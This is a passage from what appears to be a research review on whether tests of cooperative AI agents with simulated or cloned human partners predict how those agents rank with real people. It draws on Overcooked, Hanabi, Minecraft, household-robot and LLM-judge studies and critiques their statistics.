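Testing with a separate simulated person removes the quirks that only the training partner has, but not those that both share. Carroll and colleagues' two clones both received the same hand-designed, 64-number description of the kitchen. If people respond to something that the description leaves out, neither clone can respond to it. An agent trained with one clone can learn to rely on this lack of response and still do well with the other, while a self-play agent has had no chance to learn this. The test is therefore likely to favor the agent trained with the clone, which may be one reason its lead over the self-play agent was smaller with people.

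A similar problem can arise when the judge and the agent are language models from the same company. Bodhwani and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge the same conversations. GPT-5.5 gave scores about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. That gap wouldn't affect comparisons if it were the same for every agent, but it was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for the others. This directly measures differential bias, although it can't show whether Claude scored Claude agents too high or GPT-5.5 scored them too low. The bias was too small to change the overall ranking.

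Adding more simulators or judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Averaging four judges produced the same number of errors on close pairs as the best single judge, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. Bodhwani and colleagues also replaced their simulated customer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5.4, and the judge's ranking matched task success about as well as before (0.93). This suggests that the result doesn't depend on which of the two models plays the customer, but both are language models and may differ from people in the same ways.

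### People adapt to some agents more than to others

Real people learn an agent's habits, which a simulated person with a fixed policy cannot do, and this learning helps some agents more than others. Suppose a rigid agent scores 40% with new users and 60% once they have learned to work around it. A more flexible agent starts at 65% and rises only to 68%, because people have less to work around. A test with a simulated person who never learns might reproduce the starting scores exactly and show a 25-point lead for the flexible agent, but its lead with experienced users would be 8 points. Carroll and colleagues suspect that a similar effect narrowed the gap between agents in their human study.

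The bias can also run the other way. An agent that keeps revising its guess about a person's goal may change its behavior just as the person is getting used to it, while an agent that just follows commands is easy to predict. The size and even the direction of the bias can depend on how long people use the agents, so two agents might rank differently after ten minutes of use than after a month.

### People withhold information, lose patience and leave

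Simulated users usually answer every question and stay until the task is over, which favors agents that demand a lot of the user. Suppose agent A asks five questions before acting and succeeds 85% of the time if the user stays, while agent B asks one question and succeeds 70% of the time. With a simulated user who never leaves, A leads by 15 points. If each question makes 8% of the remaining real users give up, A succeeds with 0.85 × 0.92⁵, or 56%, and B with 0.70 × 0.92, or 64%. The simulation overstates A's success rate by 29 points and B's by 6, and this differential bias of 23 points is larger than A's simulated lead.

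When people hold back information, the advantage may shift to an agent that can ask for the missing detail or work it out, because a command follower loses more without that detail.

Simulated users may also make up for an agent's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, playing the customer, switched to a different approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people, who were more likely to accuse the agent of something. If simulated customers quietly try another approach whenever an agent fails, they help error-prone agents most. The evidence is indirect because the team counted certain words and phrases in all messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. Their human study also used only one agent, so it can show that simulated customers inflate a score, but not whether they inflate one agent's score more than another's.

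Bodhwani and colleagues tested 12 versions of a retail agent with six types of simulated customer, who differed in cooperativeness, patience and assertiveness. Average success fell from 47% with the benchmark's standard customer to 27%. The ranking of the versions stayed fairly similar (a correlation of 0.83), which suggests that much of the bias was shared across versions. But the team had deliberately weakened some versions, for instance by cutting off their output, and those would come last with almost any customer, so versions of similar quality would be a harder test of whether the ranking holds.

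### Errors in the agent's own model of the person

An agent that infers goals has its own model of how people act, and errors in that model can also lead the agent to help with the wrong thing. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how large this effect can be in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their agent represents a goal as θ, a list of numbers describing the reward, and picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under its model of the person. They compare this θ with the one the agent would have picked using a perfect model.

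The paper's first result is that when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a large error in the inferred goal. This holds even if the model is nearly right in every situation and for every possible goal, and the recorded actions are the person's most likely ones. The squared error in the inferred goal can exceed half of the largest squared distance between any two goals.

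They illustrate this with a person who chooses a number between 0 and 1 and whose reward is highest when the number equals θ. If the agent sees a choice of 0.9, its model points to a θ near 1. But suppose that people with a θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number extremely close to 0.9. The range is so narrow that they still almost never choose a number in it, so the model is almost exactly right about their behavior overall. Even so, the single choice the agent saw is overwhelming evidence for a θ near 0.

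The example works only because the oddity sits exactly where the data happen to be. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and under stronger conditions they prove that

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average of D(π* ‖ π̃).

θ* is the true goal, θ̃ the inferred one, π* the person's real policy and π̃ the agent's model of it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person visits. The constant c comes from the main condition, strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward by at least a fixed amount as θ varies. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this condition fails. They also assume that with a perfect model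 of the person, the recordings would identify a single goal.

Under these conditions, a better model of the person lowers the limit on the error only slowly. The bound is on the squared error, so halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 30%. The constants can also be large. If the person misjudges how the world responds to actions, the limit on the divergence grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. As in the simulation lemma, the effect of an error can grow with the square of the task's horizon.

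Their experiments were more encouraging than these limits. In one, ten people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft, and the agent had to infer where the landing pad was. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An agent that assumed they were near-perfect pilots therefore got the location wrong, but its error shrank as its model became more like the players. However, the "true" person in this test was a clone trained on all ten players' flights, so the test did not include differences between players or learning during play.

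*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that a wrong model of people's mistakes harmed inference far more than the mistakes did. One of its simulated people looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because it can't see a better one further away. An agent that expects occasional random errors concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. The agent avoids this error if it knows that the person looks only a few steps ahead.

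This can bias a comparison between inferring goals and following commands. If researchers test a goal-inferring agent with a simulated person whose errors exactly match the agent's model, that model will be perfect in simulation but wrong about real people. The maze study of the three red keys came close to testing its agent this way. A command follower has no such model, so the simulation is likely to overstate the benefit of inferring goals.

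## Cooperative games: the same agents with cloned partners and with people

Much of the evidence on whether results with simulated partners hold with people comes from Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version for their 2019 study. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that have used the game to study how agents play with unfamiliar partners. A few of these papers report agents' rankings both with cloned partners and with people.

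### The 2019 experiment

Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. The cooks can't talk. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, most of them meant to make coordination difficult:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate half, one closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving counter.
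- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop in which the cooks block each other unless they go the same way round.
- Forced Coordination puts the onions and dishes on one side and the pots on the other, so neither cook can make soup alone.
- Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a counter. Passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them around it, but players have to think of that.

The team recorded pairs of people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, in games of about 1,200 steps. They dropped unfinished games and those that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They used a random half of these games to make a clone for training and the other half to make a clone for testing, which they called the human proxy. They trained five candidates for each role and picked a pair by hand in which the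 proxy played slightly better, because real people would probably outplay their clone too.

The team trained three kinds of agent by reinforcement learning. One trained by self-play. Another used population-based training, in which three agents practiced together and altered copies of the best replaced the worst. The third trained with the first clone, and the team hoped it would work well with people. The team also used that clone as an agent, to see how well imitation alone would perform.

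The self-play and population agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the imitator. The clone-trained agent outscored both with the proxy, and the imitator's scores generally fell in between. Carroll and colleagues tested the imitator only in simulation. They argue indirectly that it would have scored lower than the clone-trained agent with people too, since in some kitchens the clone-trained agent and a person outscored two people, and an imitator seldom does better than the players it copies.

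They also tried planners, in two kitchens. A planner built on the assumption that its partner would follow the best joint plan scored higher with a copy of itself than the self-play agents did, but its score fell sharply with the proxy, mostly because the proxy moved more slowly than planned. A planner given an exact model of the proxy did much better. A planner given the training clone as its model instead got stuck in the loops described earlier. So an exact model of the partner helped, but a slightly wrong one could do harm, at least for planners and clones that never acted at random. The planners were not tested with people, so it is unclear how they would have done with a person, who might have broken the loop by doing something else.

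The human study had 60 participants. Each played all five kitchens with one of the three reinforcement-learning agents. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. It also scored highest overall, but its lead was smaller than in simulation.

### Checking the human result

An analysis of variance compares the differences between agents with the scatter among scores for the same agent. Carroll and colleagues report F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01. The 2 is the number of agents minus one, and the 224 is roughly the number of scores minus the number of quantities the analysis estimated. The analysis seems to have counted every game as a separate observation, because one average score for each of the sixty participants would have given 57 instead of 224.

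This overstates the evidence for the advantage, though the advantage may well be real. A quick player tends to score well in every kitchen, so one person's scores are correlated. Assuming about four usable games per participant, a correlation of 0.3 lowers F to about 3.4 and raises p to about .04, and a correlation of 0.5 raises p to about .08.

The team also removed 41 games after inspecting them. Some were broken, but in many the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these people knew their partner was an AI and wanted to see where it would fail. With those games included, the clone-trained agent still beat the population agent, but its lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). The paper reports the overall test as F(2,250) = 4.10, p < .01, but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about .018. Excluding such players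 makes sense for measuring how well an agent cooperates with someone who is trying, but an agent released to the public will also meet people who aren't.

The two tests also used slightly different agents. After the human study, the team improved the training settings and updated the simulated results, but did not repeat the study with people. Part of the drop from the simulated results to the human ones may therefore come from comparing newer agents with older ones.

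### People learn to work around an agent

Carroll and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to people's ability to adapt to an agent, which the proxy lacks. In Coordination Ring, for example, self-play agents usually kept going in one direction and colliding with the person until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and waited for that soup while the person filled the other pot. A person can notice these habits and work around them. The clone-trained agent already used both pots and often followed the person's route, so its partner had less to gain by adapting. This explanation is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of adaptation from the other differences between the two tests.

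*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence from a larger study. It introduces COLE, a method that keeps a growing pool of strategies and trains each new one mainly with those that cooperate worst. With a cloned partner, COLE scored highest in all five kitchens. Then 130 students played each kitchen twice, once with COLE and once with one of four rival agents. With the students, COLE was clearly ahead in three kitchens and about level with three of its rivals in Cramped Room. In Coordination Ring, it came slightly behind MEP, a rival trained with a pool of partners rewarded for behaving differently from one another.

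The recordings suggest this happened because MEP always went counterclockwise, and people quickly learned to fit in with that. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which caused more collisions. The students also gave MEP slightly better ratings in that kitchen, including for how well they understood its intentions. The more flexible agent did slightly worse here because its partners could learn, an effect that a test with a fixed clone would miss.

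People improve at the game itself, too. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 80 participants scored higher as they played more rounds. About half had described themselves as Overcooked novices, so some of the rise probably had little to do with any particular agent. The order of agents was random, which keeps this learning from favoring one agent over another. But each participant played only one 60-second round with each agent, so we can infer little from the study about how the agents would rank after an hour.

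### Human data or just variety

Clones act more randomly than self-play agents, so an agent that trains with one meets more situations. This variety, rather than the clone's similarity to people, might be why training with a clone helps. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because their population agent was supposed to be more robust and still did badly.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed that varied training partners could help a lot. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 self-play agents separately, so that they develop different habits. It saves a copy of each agent at the start, middle and end of its training. A new agent then trains with all 96 copies, and because the copies no longer change, the new agent has to adapt to them.

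This agent scored higher than its rivals when paired with a cloned proxy, with unfamiliar self-play agents and with agents that had learned nothing. It also scored higher than them with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents and earned ten cents per soup. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-play agent when paired with either the proxy or people. Unlike the 2019 analysis, this one accounted for each participant playing many games.

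A design choice that mattered in simulation also mattered with people. When Strouse and colleagues left out the beginner and intermediate partners, deliveries with the proxy fell from 10.6 per game to 4.7, and people also delivered far fewer soups with that version. Developers often want simulation to help them identify such choices.

Liang and colleagues' results contradicted the evidence up to 2021 suggesting that training did not need recordings of people. They tested agents in Counter Circuit and a harder version of it, Multi-strategy Counter, in which the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. Their method, GAMMA, learns a model of playing styles from recorded games and uses it to generate new training partners. The table shows average scores with people for six of the nine agents. CoMeDi is another way to build a varied pool of partners, by searching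 for ones that play badly with one another but still cooperate.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26 | 34 |
| CoMeDi pool | 57 | 27 |
| MEP pool | 76 | 64 |
| Clone of human players | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA, from the MEP pool | 81 | 88 |
| GAMMA, from the MEP pool and human recordings | 91 | 93 |

The clone-trained agent scored at least twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, which reverses the result from 2021. Both studies tested their agents with real people, so a faulty simulated human can't explain the disagreement. But the two teams didn't build the agents equally well. Strouse and colleagues made their training clone from half of only five human games per kitchen, while Liang and colleagues had 20 to 50 recordings. Liang and colleagues, in turn, trained their version of Fictitious Co-Play with 8 self-play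 agents instead of 32. That alone probably doesn't account for the drop, since Strouse and colleagues still got 9.1 deliveries with the proxy when they used 8. The two teams also used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. It seems safer to apply each result only to the agents tested than to draw a general conclusion about human data.

Liang and colleagues also report an outdated set of scores from play with people, which gives a rough idea of how much such results vary between tests. In Counter Circuit, the GAMMA agent built from the Fictitious Co-Play pool scored 78 in the older set and 58 in the newer one. The agents' rankings changed less than their scores. Among the six agents with the same names in both sets, one adjacent pair swapped places in each kitchen.

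### A tie with the clone and a large gap with people

The same study shows the clearest difference between results with a clone and results with people. With a held-out proxy, the clone-trained agent scored about the same as versions of GAMMA that used human recordings. With people in Counter Circuit, GAMMA scored 91 and the clone-trained agent scored 54. In the harder kitchen, the scores were 93 and 85, and the difference was not significant.

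A tie in simulation that becomes a 37-point gap with people is a large differential bias, in the direction one would expect when the clones used for training and testing share weaknesses. Liang and colleagues anticipated this and did not use the proxy to judge agents that had trained with a clone. They did use it for agents trained only with artificial pools, and GAMMA improved those agents' average score with the proxy for all three kinds of pool. With people, GAMMA raised the average in all six comparisons, although the gain for the MEP pool in Counter Circuit could easily be chance.

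A follow-up, *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025), had a milder version of the problem. It added an adversary to GAMMA that searches for generated partners that play well with copies of themselves but badly with the agent in training. When paired with the proxy, the resulting agent, GOAT, clearly beat four rivals in both kitchens. When paired with 40 people, it scored 38% more than the previous best method in Multi-strategy Counter, but its score in Counter Circuit was not statistically different from those of MEP and GAMMA.

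Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three agents were close to the best possible score in Counter Circuit. That could be right, because a weak partner leaves more of the work to the agent, so differences between agents may show up with a clumsy clone but not with a competent person. In that case, tests with the clone overstate how much a better agent helps capable players.

Their p-values are less trustworthy than their averages. For GOAT against CoMeDi in the harder kitchen, they report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. With forty people who each played with each agent once, a p-value that small would require a difference more than a thousand times its standard error. The analysis presumably counted many moments from the same game as separate observations, a more extreme form of the problem in the 2019 study. The 38% lead may still be real, but we can't use the reported p-value to judge how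 certain it is.

### Self-play across many kitchens

Agents trained by self-play in a single kitchen did poorly with people in every study that tried it. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this might depend on using only one kitchen. They wrote that training on many layouts might force an agent to learn more general ways of cooperating, and that self-play might then become more competitive with other training methods.

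Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents by self-play across a wide variety of randomly generated kitchens. These agents cooperated better with unfamiliar copies, trained from different random starting points, than agents trained in one kitchen with a varied pool of partners. They also scored higher with people than the pool-trained agents did, and people rated them above all the other agents. The simulated and human results agreed, but they contradicted the conclusion many readers had drawn from the 2019 results, that self-play produces agents that work poorly with people. The earlier failure came from self-play in one kitchen, which lets an agent get by with a fixed routine.

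Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of variety by training a pool of partners across generated kitchens and then training a new agent with that pool, again in many kitchens. The agent also had to predict the kitchen's next state, which it could not do well without anticipating its partner. It ranked first with unfamiliar copies, with cloned proxies and with 73 people, even though it had never trained in the test kitchens and most of its rivals had.

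Of these studies, Zhang and colleagues' comes closest to testing an agent that infers something about its partner. They could estimate from the agent's internal state whether an artificial partner was a beginner or an expert, and the estimate improved during a game. With people, the estimates loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience participants reported. The agent also changed its behavior to suit its partner's skill. When one pot needed one more onion and a nearer pot needed two, it tended to finish the first soup with a weak partner, but with a strong one it tended to put its onion in the nearer pot, apparently relying on the partner to add another. The results don't show that the agent could infer what someone wanted, because everyone in the game wants to deliver soup and the agent only had to work out how its partner played.

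### Where the orders agree

| Study | People | Order with artificial partners | Order with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | Clone-trained ahead of self-play and population | Same overall, level in two of five kitchens |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | Fictitious Co-Play, then clone-trained, then self-play | Same |
| Li and colleagues | 130 | COLE first in all five kitchens | First in three, about level in one, second in one |
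| Liang and colleagues | 80 | GAMMA with human data level with clone-trained | GAMMA far ahead in one kitchen, no clear difference in the other |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | GOAT first in both kitchens | First in one, level with two rivals in the other |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | New agent first | Same |

No new method that won with artificial partners went on to lose overall with people. This is somewhat encouraging, but developers improve a method by testing it with simulated partners, and one that then failed with people would be harder to publish. Strouse and colleagues say they used simulated results to choose which agents to test with people. Agreement about older methods is more informative because the team has less stake in the result. In the best example, two separate teams found that clone-trained agents outperformed agents trained by single-kitchen self-play, both with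 clones and with people.

The disagreements mostly involve agents with similar scores or results from individual kitchens. This fits the earlier calculation that a modest differential bias can reverse a small lead but not a large one. The exception is the 37-point gap in Counter Circuit, where one of the agents had trained with a clone much like the one used to test it.

### Weak clones in the hardest kitchens

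The clones are least convincing in two kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Carroll and colleagues' first three kitchens, most clones playing with themselves scored about as much as an average person, but in these two they scored much less. Strouse and colleagues made new clones from their own recordings and found the same pattern. Yet researchers now rely on clones most in Counter Circuit, which later teams usually chose for their human studies because it allows many strategies and separates good agents from mediocre ones.

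More recent clones were trained on little more data. Zhang and colleagues built each test clone from five games in the 2019 recordings, or three for Forced Coordination. A sample this small can include only a few pairs of players, and the 2019 team had already removed the pairs that scored worst. The clones therefore lack both the unusual strategies and the uncooperative behavior that appeared when people played with the agents.

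Still, when Carroll and colleagues checked how well each model predicted what people did in games with the agents, the clones did fairly well and the self-play and population agents did badly. A self-play agent is in effect trained for a partner that acts like itself, so even a crude clone was a more accurate model of people.

### Equal scores and unequal preferences

Games with cloned partners yield a score but don't measure whether people enjoy playing with the agent. In Strouse and colleagues' study, people delivered about as many soups with the clone-trained agent as with a population-trained one, but they preferred the clone-trained agent (p = .003). Participants complained about partners that got stuck until someone moved out of their way, which can be irritating even when it barely lowers the score.

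In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited number of hints to help one another play cards in the right order. Agents trained by self-play tend to invent private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, which no person would guess. Other-Play, a training method designed for unfamiliar partners, is meant to prevent this by shuffling interchangeable features, such as the colors, during training, so that a code based on a particular color stops working.

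Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had people play with an Other-Play agent and with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Team scores showed no statistically significant difference, but players clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about their experience with the agents, and they generally viewed the Other-Play agent negatively.

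## Assistants in virtual houses and building games

In the Minecraft house-building game of Laidlaw and colleagues, the agent has to infer the person's hidden blueprint from her moves, whereas agents in the cooking game knew what their partners wanted. Their study is therefore one of the few direct tests of whether the advantage of a goal-inferring agent in simulation holds with real people. The agent's task is easier in larger studies set in virtual homes, where it knows the chore from the start and has to guess only which part its partner will do.

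### How the building assistant infers the house

The assistant's neural network takes in everything the two players have done so far. It estimates how likely each type of block is at every spot in the grid, what the person will do next, which moves look promising and how many points are still to come. A tree search then uses these estimates to compare sequences of moves. Suppose the network estimates a 70% chance that a spot holds stone and a 30% chance that it stays empty. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the chance of stone were 40%, the same move would be worth −0.2 points, and the assistant would do better to wait and watch.

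An assistant trained with PPO, the standard algorithm, has to learn to predict the house while also learning to act on its predictions. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. With a cloned builder as partner, the best PPO version built 7% of the house, while the assistant that searches built 27%. The searching assistant's help also seems to have depended on watching its partner over time. In another simulated test, it built 25% of the house, but a version with no memory of earlier moves made no measurable contribution (−0.6%, ±5.2 points).

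### The same assistants with sixteen people

The two rival assistants learned by imitation. One learned to predict a builder's next move from 10,000 games played by a clone, with the blueprint removed. It then made the move itself when it was confident in its prediction, much as code-completion tools do. The other started from that model and trained further on nine recordings of an experienced player helping people build. The team tried 540 combinations of training settings to make it perform as well as possible.

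The table counts only the placing and breaking of blocks as actions.

| Assistant | Simulated person's actions | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness, rated by people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 ± 4 | – | – |
| Imitator | 240 ± 4 | 2.3% | Not tested |
| Imitator, fine-tuned on a human helper | 241 ± 4 | 2.9% | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| Goal-inferring | 179 ± 11 | 26.0% | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | Not tested | – | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

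The goal-inferring assistant saved the simulated person 27% of her actions, and the imitators saved her about 2%. But the simulated person was the same piKL model that the goal-inferring assistant had trained with, while the fine-tuned imitator had trained with a plain clone. Some of the gap could therefore have come from testing the goal-inferring assistant with its training partner.

The 16 people in the human study were new to all the assistants. According to Laidlaw and colleagues' project page, each participant had a different house, which none of the assistants had seen before. Participants built their house five times, first for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with the goal-inferring assistant and with the expert. The order of these conditions varied so that none benefited more than another from practice. Nobody told participants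 which assistant they had, or that the assistants differed.

People rated the goal-inferring assistant 1.4 points above the imitator. The ± figures for ratings are 90% confidence intervals, narrower than the usual 95% ones, but the ratings would be clearly apart with either. Participants said the imitator was no help at all. They were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the goal-inferring assistant understood the correction and broke others.

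The evidence that the goal-inferring assistant saved people work is weaker. Participants placed and broke fewer blocks with it than alone (one-sided t-test, p < .05). Because a one-sided test tests only for a saving, the more common two-sided p-value would be twice as large and could be anywhere below .10. The paper shows the size of the saving in a chart but doesn't give a number, which makes it hard to compare with the 27% in simulation. The two assistants ranked in the same order with people as in simulation, but it is less clear whether the difference between them was similar in size.

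### Nobody could give an order

The study supports the claim that inferring goals works better than imitation, at least in this game. It can't show whether inferring goals works better than following commands, because players can only move, place blocks and break them, and have no way to send messages. A player who could type "dig out the foundation" or "finish the roof in oak" might save just as much work with a far simpler assistant, and spend less time correcting wrong guesses.

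The imitator was also fairly weak for its kind, since it learned from only nine recordings of a human helper. With a thousand, it might have come closer to the expert's rating. The team left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. That method is hard to apply here because more than half of an assistant's moves are walking, and people can't easily say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

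Participants had already built their house at least once before they met their first assistant. They probably worked in a more orderly way than on a first attempt, which would make it easier for the assistant to infer what they were building. A person still deciding what to build would be harder to help, but none of the simulated or real people were in that position.

### Partners who step aside

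In *Habitat 3.0*, Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) tested robots in a simulated house where a robot and a person carry two objects to their proper places. The robot knows where both objects should go, so it mainly has to work out which one its partner will take. One robot had trained with a single partner that learned alongside it, and another with three scripted partners, of whom one moved the first object, one moved the second, and one moved both.

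The team tested both robots with ten simulated partners. Each robot had trained with about a third of them. Then 30 people took the partner's role using a keyboard and mouse, for ten rounds alone and ten with each robot.

| Measure | Single-partner robot, simulated | Three-partner robot, simulated | Single-partner robot, people | Three-partner robot, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds completed | 51% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
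| Speed, where working alone is 100% | 106% | 102% | 134% | 123% |
| Robot's share of the objects moved | 45% | 53% | 36% | 44% |
| Rounds with a collision | 25% | 17% | 12% | 13% |

Puig and colleagues conclude that simulated partners can indicate how robots will rank with people. The two robots ranked in the same order on speed in both settings, but this is weak evidence. With simulated partners, they differed by only 4 points, while the single-partner robot's speed varied by about 34 points. People did significantly better with either robot than alone, but the difference between the robots was not significant.

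The simulation was more useful for comparing the robots' shares of the work. The three-partner robot moved 8 percentage points more of the objects than the other robot with both simulated and human partners, and the confidence intervals from the human study don't overlap. Both robots' shares were 9 points lower with people than in simulation, so the simulation's error canceled out when the team compared the two robots.

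The largest gap in simulation was in success rate, which was 21 percentage points higher for the three-partner robot than for the single-partner robot. With people, both robots completed every round. People guessed what the robot was about to do and changed their plans, or moved out of its way. The simulated partners did this much less, which hurt the single-partner robot most because it had learned to rely on one partner's habits. A developer who chose by success rate in simulation would have picked the three-partner robot for robustness that these people didn't need. But success rate can't show which robot is better when both complete every round, and the three-partner robot might have done better on a harder task.

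### A partner who doesn't wait

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator for longer chores described in ordinary language, such as putting the toys in the toy box and then setting the plants next to each other on a shelf. Some chores include steps that only the person can do, like washing dishes.

One of two language models chose the robot's actions. The larger was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, prompted to pick the next action from a written description of the house and a list of what it had done so far. The smaller had 8 billion parameters, was trained to copy the larger model's successful runs, and was 8.6 times as fast. In the simulated tests, the larger model also controlled the simulated person. In the human study, 129 people without special training worked on chores from a set of 1,000, either alone, with another person who steered the robot,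 or with a robot controlled by one of the two models.

| Who did the chore | Steps, simulated person | Steps, real person | Robot's share of the work, real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 2,519 | 3,047 | – |
| Person and large model | 3,295 | 4,268 | 16% |
| Person and small model | 3,229 | 3,443 | 26% |
| Two people | – | 2,370 | 59% |

The two models were practically tied with a simulated person, but the small model needed 19% fewer steps with real people. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its speed, which makes sense because a real person keeps working while the robot's model is choosing an action, and may fetch a cup before a slow model selects that action. The robot also did a smaller share of the work with people, at most 26% compared with about 60% with a simulated partner, which is consistent with this explanation.

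The simulated person also made the robot look less reliable than it was. Pairs with a simulated person completed 70% to 73% of the chores, while pairs with a real person completed 91% or 92%, because people made up for the robot's mistakes.

Both simulated and real partners took longer working with the robot than working alone. The large model added 31% to the number of steps in simulation and 40% with people, while the small model added 28% and 13%. The chores themselves did not cause the slowdown, since two people needed 22% fewer steps than one. Simulation therefore showed correctly that the robot was not ready to save anyone time, but it was a poor guide to which model to use.

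The same experiments give a rough idea of how much knowing a partner's plans would help. When a single large model controlled both the robot and the simulated person, the chore took 2,298 steps, 30% fewer than with separate models. An agent that had to infer the plan would probably gain less, because the single model could also change what the partner did. Researchers cannot run this comparison with a real person.

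### Cooks who hardly speak

An assistant's thinking time also changed the rankings in *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), where the assistant watches a simulated user cook, tidy a home or change phone settings, and can help only by sending text advice. When every message arrived after the same short delay, simulated cooks finished 60.9% of their dishes on time with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 40.7% with Meta's Muse Glimmer. When each message took as long as the model needed to produce it, Gemini 4 Argon fell to 33.1% and Muse Glimmer led with 42.7%. A test in which the world waits for the agent therefore overstates how well slow agents perform. All of these cooks were simulated, but the result supports the explanation for the gap between the two robot models.

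The results also depended on which model played the cook. With the same assistant, 28.9% of dishes were finished on time when Gemini 3.1 Pro played the cook, compared with 2.2% when the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B did.

Zheng and colleagues gave each simulated user a level of skill, trust in AI, working speed and tolerance for interruptions. To check these personas, they had 45 people play the cooking game, each with three unnamed assistants. On most traits, people differed from one another much as the simulated users did. Among people who wanted step-by-step help, 48% of messages asked for guidance, compared with 21% among those who wanted few interruptions. For simulated users, the figures were 44% and 18%. Both real and simulated users also disputed the assistant's advice more often when they trusted AI less.

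But these comparisons score differences between groups, and simulated cooks' overall results can still be far from people's. Cooking efficiency compares a cook's time with that of an error-free run, and an unfinished dish counts as zero. Faster people were 2.3 points more efficient than cautious people, and the gap between the matching simulated groups was 1.6 points, which gave a similarity score of 0.82 out of 1. Yet people's efficiency was about 75%, while the simulated cooks' was about 11%.

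The simulated cooks and the real people differed most in how much they talked. Simulated cooks sent 16.1 messages per 100 time steps, and people sent 0.39. Part of this gap comes from how the team counted time, but simulated cooks still sent 30 times as many messages when time was counted the same way for both groups. Simulated cooks replied to 79% of the assistant's messages within ten steps, while people replied to 2%. About 24% of the simulated cooks' messages announced their next action, compared with 1% of people's. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the simulated cooks talked so much because the program repeatedly prompted them to decide whether to say something.

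Talkative simulated cooks, like simulated customers who volunteer too much, make the task easier for an assistant that relies on being told things. They also favor an assistant that asks questions. In an invented example, such an assistant succeeds 80% of the time when the user answers and 40% of the time when she doesn't, while one that only watches succeeds 60% of the time either way. At the simulated cooks' reply rate, the assistant that asks succeeds about 72% of the time (0.79 × 80% + 0.21 × 40%) and leads by 12 points. At the real cooks' reply rate, it succeeds about 41% of the time and trails by 19 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because the reply rates cover all of an assistant's messages, and people may answer a direct question more often than they respond to a tip. The real cooks also had to type replies on the keyboard they were using to cook, so they would probably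 say more to an assistant they could talk to aloud.

Participants in the human study ranked their three assistants, and the team compared these rankings with two language models' scores for the quality of the help. The scores agreed with people's preferences in 78.5% of comparisons between two assistants, where chance would give 50%. The models scored the participants' own sessions, so this agreement supports using the models as judges, but the study didn't test whether simulated cooks rank assistants as people do.

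## Robots, shared control and prostheses

A robot that feeds or washes someone has to touch them, so a simulated person needs a body as well as a way of choosing actions. That body can be the wrong height or sit too upright. Such errors are easier to find than a wrong guess about what someone wants, because researchers can measure a real person's height and posture.

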